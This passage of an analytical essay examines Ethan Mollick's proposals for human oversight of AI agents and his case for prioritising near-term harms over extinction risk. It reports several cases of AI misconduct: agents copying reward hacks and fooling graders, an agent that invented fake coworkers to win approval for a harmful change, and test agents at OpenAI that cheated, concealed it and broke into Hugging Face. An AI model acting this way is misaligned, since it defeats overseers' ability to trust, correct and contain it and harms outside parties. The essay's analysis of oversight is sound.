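Researchers have since tested some remedies of the general kind he called for. Telling people that a message comes from AI seems to achieve little. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that such labels made no difference in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, even though most participants believed the labels. Telling people what the AI is trying to do works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card with the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions, and this kind of disclosure reduced its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helped. As a technological remedy, Costello and colleagues told the model to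 give only accurate information, which made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

Most of these measures depend on whoever runs the chatbot. A company using something like Vendy has no reason to announce the chatbot's secret goal unless the law requires it, and a foreign influence campaign would ignore the law. General education is more robust because it doesn't need the persuader's cooperation.

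### The Twilight Factory

Unlike Vendy, which tries to influence a person's choice, an agent can make the choice itself. In June 2026 Mollick described testing Claude Fable by asking it for a map of how far a traveller could get from various cities in a given time. Fable assigned research to other AIs and collected details of more than 2,200 flights, along with rail timetables and road speeds. It made hundreds of small judgement calls without Mollick understanding them or having a chance to weigh in. He called the result "the ultimate black box" and thought the full process would have been too long to be worth following.

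Mollick could still ask for changes at the end. When he noticed that the map gave only estimates for remote places such as Greenland, he told Fable to find the actual travel times, and it did. This kind of control works only for choices that are visible in the finished product. Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, quotes Mollick comparing himself to a patron who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges it: "I no longer steer; I commission." Carrigan agrees that people can't direct the new models in the sustained way they could in 2025.

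In August Mollick published a post in One Useful Thing, "Agency and Agents", proposing a way to bring people back into work done by AI agents. It begins with a July 2026 incident in which about 700 AI agents undergoing security tests at OpenAI cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and data. Mollick thinks AI companies want agents that organise themselves and work for long periods, while people only give instructions and judge the output. One firm, StrongDM, already has a "Software Factory" in which no human writes or reviews the code. Mollick compares it to a dark factory, where machines do so much of the work that the owner can turn off the lights. He accepts that this can make sense for software, which is relatively easy to check, but thinks it is the wrong goal for most organisations.

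His alternative is the Twilight Factory, which he developed with his wife and research partner, Lilach Mollick. Agents still do most of the work, but one of them, the facilitator, decides when to involve people. It should ask for approval before any agent spends money, contacts outsiders or opens sensitive material. Mollick saw the need for this on a small scale when one of two agents helping him with a task emailed a colleague. He blamed himself because he had earlier given it permission to send messages.

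The facilitator should also turn to people for expertise and variety. AI still lags far behind human experts on parts of their work. In a study Mollick co-wrote, AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of humans, but its ideas were very similar to one another. Better prompting made them almost as diverse as people's ideas, though people still had many kinds of idea that AI did not.

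His last reason for involving a person in a decision is that the decision is interesting. If agents make all the interesting decisions and leave people with approvals, exceptions and failures, he writes, "we will have automated the wrong half of the job". People would also stop developing the judgement they will need later. This is his main argument against full automation, which he regards as the easy option even where it is wrong.

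A reader commented on the post that managers have no motive to preserve the enjoyable parts of work if doing so makes automation less efficient. Mollick's point about judgement is only a partial answer, because a company that automates its junior work saves money now and may hope to hire experts trained by someone else.

### Trusting the facilitator

A more basic weakness of the proposal is that the facilitator is itself an AI, so people see only the problems it recognises and reports. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw in the team's records that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. A facilitator reading the same records might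 also come to treat cheating as normal and not report it.

Good judgement in a single agent may not be enough either. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the records, nearly always one labelled as rejected. Warnings helped more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the records listed a cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning, so a facilitator would have to step in early.

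The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and no experiment included a facilitator that could call in a person.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests why one might be useful. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 open problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules. If the complaints had reached a person with the authority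 to stop the work, that person could have acted on them.

Mollick doesn't directly answer the objection. Part of the answer is that approval need not depend on the facilitator's judgement. A payment system can refuse any transfer that a person hasn't authorised, and withholding permission to send email would have prevented the message to Mollick's colleague. The facilitator could then concentrate on expertise, variety and interest, where a poor decision would usually harm quality rather than safety.

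Even with fixed rules, an agent may persuade the person who approves its actions. Mollick describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent that needed a human to accept its harmful software change invented people to argue for it. He jokes that fake coworkers don't count as an approval process. A safer process would show the approver the actual payment or email and evidence that doesn't come from the agent. That is practical for a single decision, but much harder for a project like the travel map, which involved hundreds of choices that Mollick never saw.

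## Mollick's case for putting nearer harms first, and the replies to it

Mollick wants policy to deal now with harms on the scale of a chatbot flattering its user or an agent emailing the wrong colleague. Each does limited damage, but he expects a great many of them, and he thinks fear of extinction is getting in the way of addressing them. He told Mills, a reporter at Axios, on 2 November 2026 that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that the focus on it "is stealing all the attention".

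### The argument and its history

Put together from *Co-Intelligence* and his interviews, the argument has four premises:

1. AI might cause a catastrophe, and this possibility deserves worry.
2. Other harms are already certain to happen.
3. Public attention is limited, and panic about extinction leaves little room for anything else.
4. Choices that people make now can change what the technology does to them.

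Mollick concludes that policy should turn to jobs, schools and health.

The second premise is stronger than Mollick needs. He told Mills that "1,000 other things" worried him and were "already going to happen", and the first he named was an effect on jobs. Wink notes that *Co-Intelligence* cites a study by Ed Felten of 1,016 occupations, in which only 36 had no overlap with what AI would soon be able to do. But overlap can mean a better job as well as a lost one, and Mollick says the change could feel "catastrophic or exciting", depending on the job. If people can still influence which it will be, as the fourth premise holds, the harm isn't certain yet, though the certainty of change may be reason enough to prepare for it.

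The book also describes more specific harms. Mollick thinks AI doing students' homework is a smaller threat to education than AI undermining the "hidden system of apprenticeship" that follows school, in which beginners learn a profession by doing its simpler work. He also cites Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's finding that AI made some recruiters lazier, so they missed applicants. Harms like these could spread through an economy without anyone deciding to accept them.

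Mollick's conclusion has hardly changed since 2024. In *Co-Intelligence* he already put "many small catastrophes" ahead of one giant one. In a November 2024 Politico interview, according to Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick*, he explained why AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities were overrated and why government needed to set clear guidelines. In a 2025 WBUR interview, the host, Meghna Chakrabarti, summed up his answer to the big fears as "Just calm down", because people still have choices about how they use AI.

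Over the same period, his estimate of AI's abilities rose from chatbots that needed constant supervision to "almost" AGI. More capable AI threatens more jobs and might also make extinction more likely, so his ranking could stay the same even if both dangers grew. But his reasons have shifted. In 2024 he relied partly on catastrophe being improbable, whereas to Mills he stressed that other harms were certain and that there was competition for attention. He has not stated a probability of extinction, so it is unclear whether his estimate of it has changed.

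### What he wants governments to do

Mollick's clearest request is for policy that encourages augmentation, using AI to make workers more capable, over automation, which replaces them. He doesn't tell Mills how a government would do this. A government could change taxes, pay for training or give employees a say in how their employer introduces AI, and these would have very different costs. Any of them would also require officials to distinguish augmentation from automation, even though the same software can do both, for example by making one accountant productive enough to replace two others.

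Mills questioned whether this was possible when the chief executives adopting AI are under pressure to deliver profits. Mollick replied that most of those he talks to don't know what to do with AI, but know that firing everyone won't give them a competitive advantage. If he is right, companies may need advice more than regulation, which weakens his own case for a policy response. The executives who talk to Mollick may also be more interested than most in keeping their staff.

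*The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) offers some independent support. It argues that AI reaches nearly every occupation but replaces the operational part of the work, and that employers hesitate to let opaque systems organise the rest. Better evidence would have to come from inside companies. Mollick told Mills he was "shocked" by how rarely journalists report the views of workers and managers.

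He is vaguer about schools and health. He says AI is damaging schools yet could become a universal tutor, and that it might improve health care in ways beyond curing cancer. He doesn't explain who would pay for the tutors or how schools would know whether they work. The "fast regulations" he proposed in 2024 are the closest he comes to a regulatory mechanism.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

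The premise about attention is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

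Reading about extinction mostly didn't make people care less about immediate harms, which it should have done if fear of extinction crowds out other worries. In the first study, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

One result did favour Mollick, from the second study, where the same headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. But the third and largest study, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they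 had read.

However, participants in these experiments could give ten points to extinction and ten to job losses, whereas newspapers have limited space on the front page and legislatures have time for only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

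Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the news of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month over the danger of extinction. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post announcing it was viewed 159 million times. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged, partly because the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes lawmakers and investors taking up the question too. Mollick spoke to Mills less than two months later, so his impression that one subject had taken over is easy to understand.

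A surge of attention to one subject doesn't prove that others lost out, because total attention to AI may have grown. The evidence on politicians is mixed. According to *Big bang, low bar*, discussion of existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though this warning doesn't show that policymakers were distracted.

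Newton, however, writes that before September 2026 the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as fantasy. If so, attention to that risk can't be the main reason for any neglect of jobs and schools in those years. People who worry about extinction also raise economic harms. In July 2026, for example, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* covered an open letter calling for action on near-term disruption. Comparing the number of hearings and news stories about AI and jobs before and after September would test Mollick's claim much more directly than a survey can.

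### The safety advocates' reply

Even if Mollick is right about attention, a small chance of extinction can outweigh harms that are certain but recoverable. Some people who build AI don't think the chance is small. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Nolan (2026) quotes his estimate in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Hubinger judges current models to be low-risk. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he worries about future AI that can improve itself.

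A 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the about eight billion people now alive, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people can find new jobs and schools can recover from a bad decade. The title *Big bang, low bar* refers to the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention.

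The estimate is the weak point, since it is one person's judgement about something without precedent. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Yet even a 0.1 percent chance would mean eight million expected deaths, so doubts about the exact figure do little to support Mollick's ranking.

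A better answer for Mollick is that work on nearer harms is more likely to succeed. Reducing the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but only if someone knows how to do it, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A labour ministry can't supply such a plan, but it can pay for retraining. Jobs could therefore be the better use of its time even if extinction is the larger problem. This answer creates a difficulty for Mollick, because his fourth premise is that people's choices can steer AI. If they can steer its effect on employment, he needs a reason to think they can't also make a catastrophe less likely.

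Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further than Hubinger. In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is a fixed limit that no amount of nearer harm could outweigh. Taken literally, it would rule out many technologies. Bengio wants AI development to slow down and does not expect enough regulation in time. He asks researchers at the leading companies to consider whether to stay, since safety work there sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control.

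Bengio's slowdown would ease some of Mollick's worries, because schools and employers would have longer to adapt. But it would also delay the tutors and medical advances that Mollick hopes for.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI had been testing its agents in isolated environments, and Fernández-Macías reports that 30 to 40 percent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to get the answers by cheating, then acted as though a scorer would read their reasoning and catch them. No such scorer existed, but they attacked Hugging Face to learn how it worked and to hide what they had done. Fernández-Macías puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, compared with 700 in Mollick's account. OpenAI took more than two months to discover what had been happening, and did so largely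 by accident.

The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who doubted the paperclip story and argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before restricting AI. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says the evidence has now arrived, much sooner than he imagined, and "we don't have good options for dealing with it". Mollick's fast regulations follow the same rule of watching for harm and acting when it appears. Gans's change of mind shows the risk that the evidence may come before anyone has a remedy ready.

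A day later, the AI critic Gary Marcus attacked the popular account of the incident that Gans had recommended. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, relies on the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Seth objects that agents are software and don't want or feel anything, so stories about their "civilisations" and sacrifices distract people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing. Marcus also quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who points out that the agents got into Hugging Face with 14 working access keys that were in public code.

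Marcus takes the incident seriously. After the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had ignored employees' security warnings months earlier, he wrote *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), which blamed the company's greed and the government's inaction. He wants OpenAI to replace its management and thinks the board should be liable if it does nothing.

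The two readings are more compatible than they sound. Weak security explains how the agents escaped, but not why they tried. Seth may be right that they feel nothing, but an AI doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. Fernández-Macías reads the incident as obedience, because the agents broke out to serve the goal they had been given. That is not very reassuring, because the hypothetical paperclip maximiser also does harm by pursuing the goal it was given.

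Marcus has the stronger case on remedies. Governments and companies can improve sandboxes and establish liability without first settling what agents are. Such measures would also make it harder to separate near harms from distant ones, as Mollick's argument does, because preventing another attack would help with both. The attack damaged a real company in 2026 and involved the loss of control that safety advocates had feared.

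### Where Mollick stands

Mills calls Mollick's view "an intellectual middle" between doom and hype. The closest view to Mollick's in that middle is that of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They treat alignment as one defence among several and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They take the prospect of AI improving itself seriously, but in their first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, which is consistent with Mollick's experience of the 182-page paper.

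| | How fast will AI advance? | How likely is extinction? | What should come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick | Exponentially, while jobs change more slowly | Worth worrying about; no number | Jobs, schools and health |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Quickly, while institutions change slowly | No number | Resilience and institutional reform |
| Bengio | Faster than he once assumed | No number; any risk is too much | Slowing down and building safer AI |
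| Gans | Danger came sooner than he expected | No number; more worried than before | Acting on the new evidence |
| Marcus | No forecast in his posts on the incident | No number | Better sandboxes and company liability |

Hubinger is the only person in this debate who gives a probability of extinction, so the others can't be ranked by how likely they think it is. The participants differ more clearly on what to do.

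Kapoor and colleagues are more specific than Mollick about medicine. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could speed up testing and what prevents wider use of computer simulations. They also warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Self-driving cars fully automate the driver's job, so a policy that always preferred augmentation would discourage them, and Mollick doesn't say whether he would make an exception.
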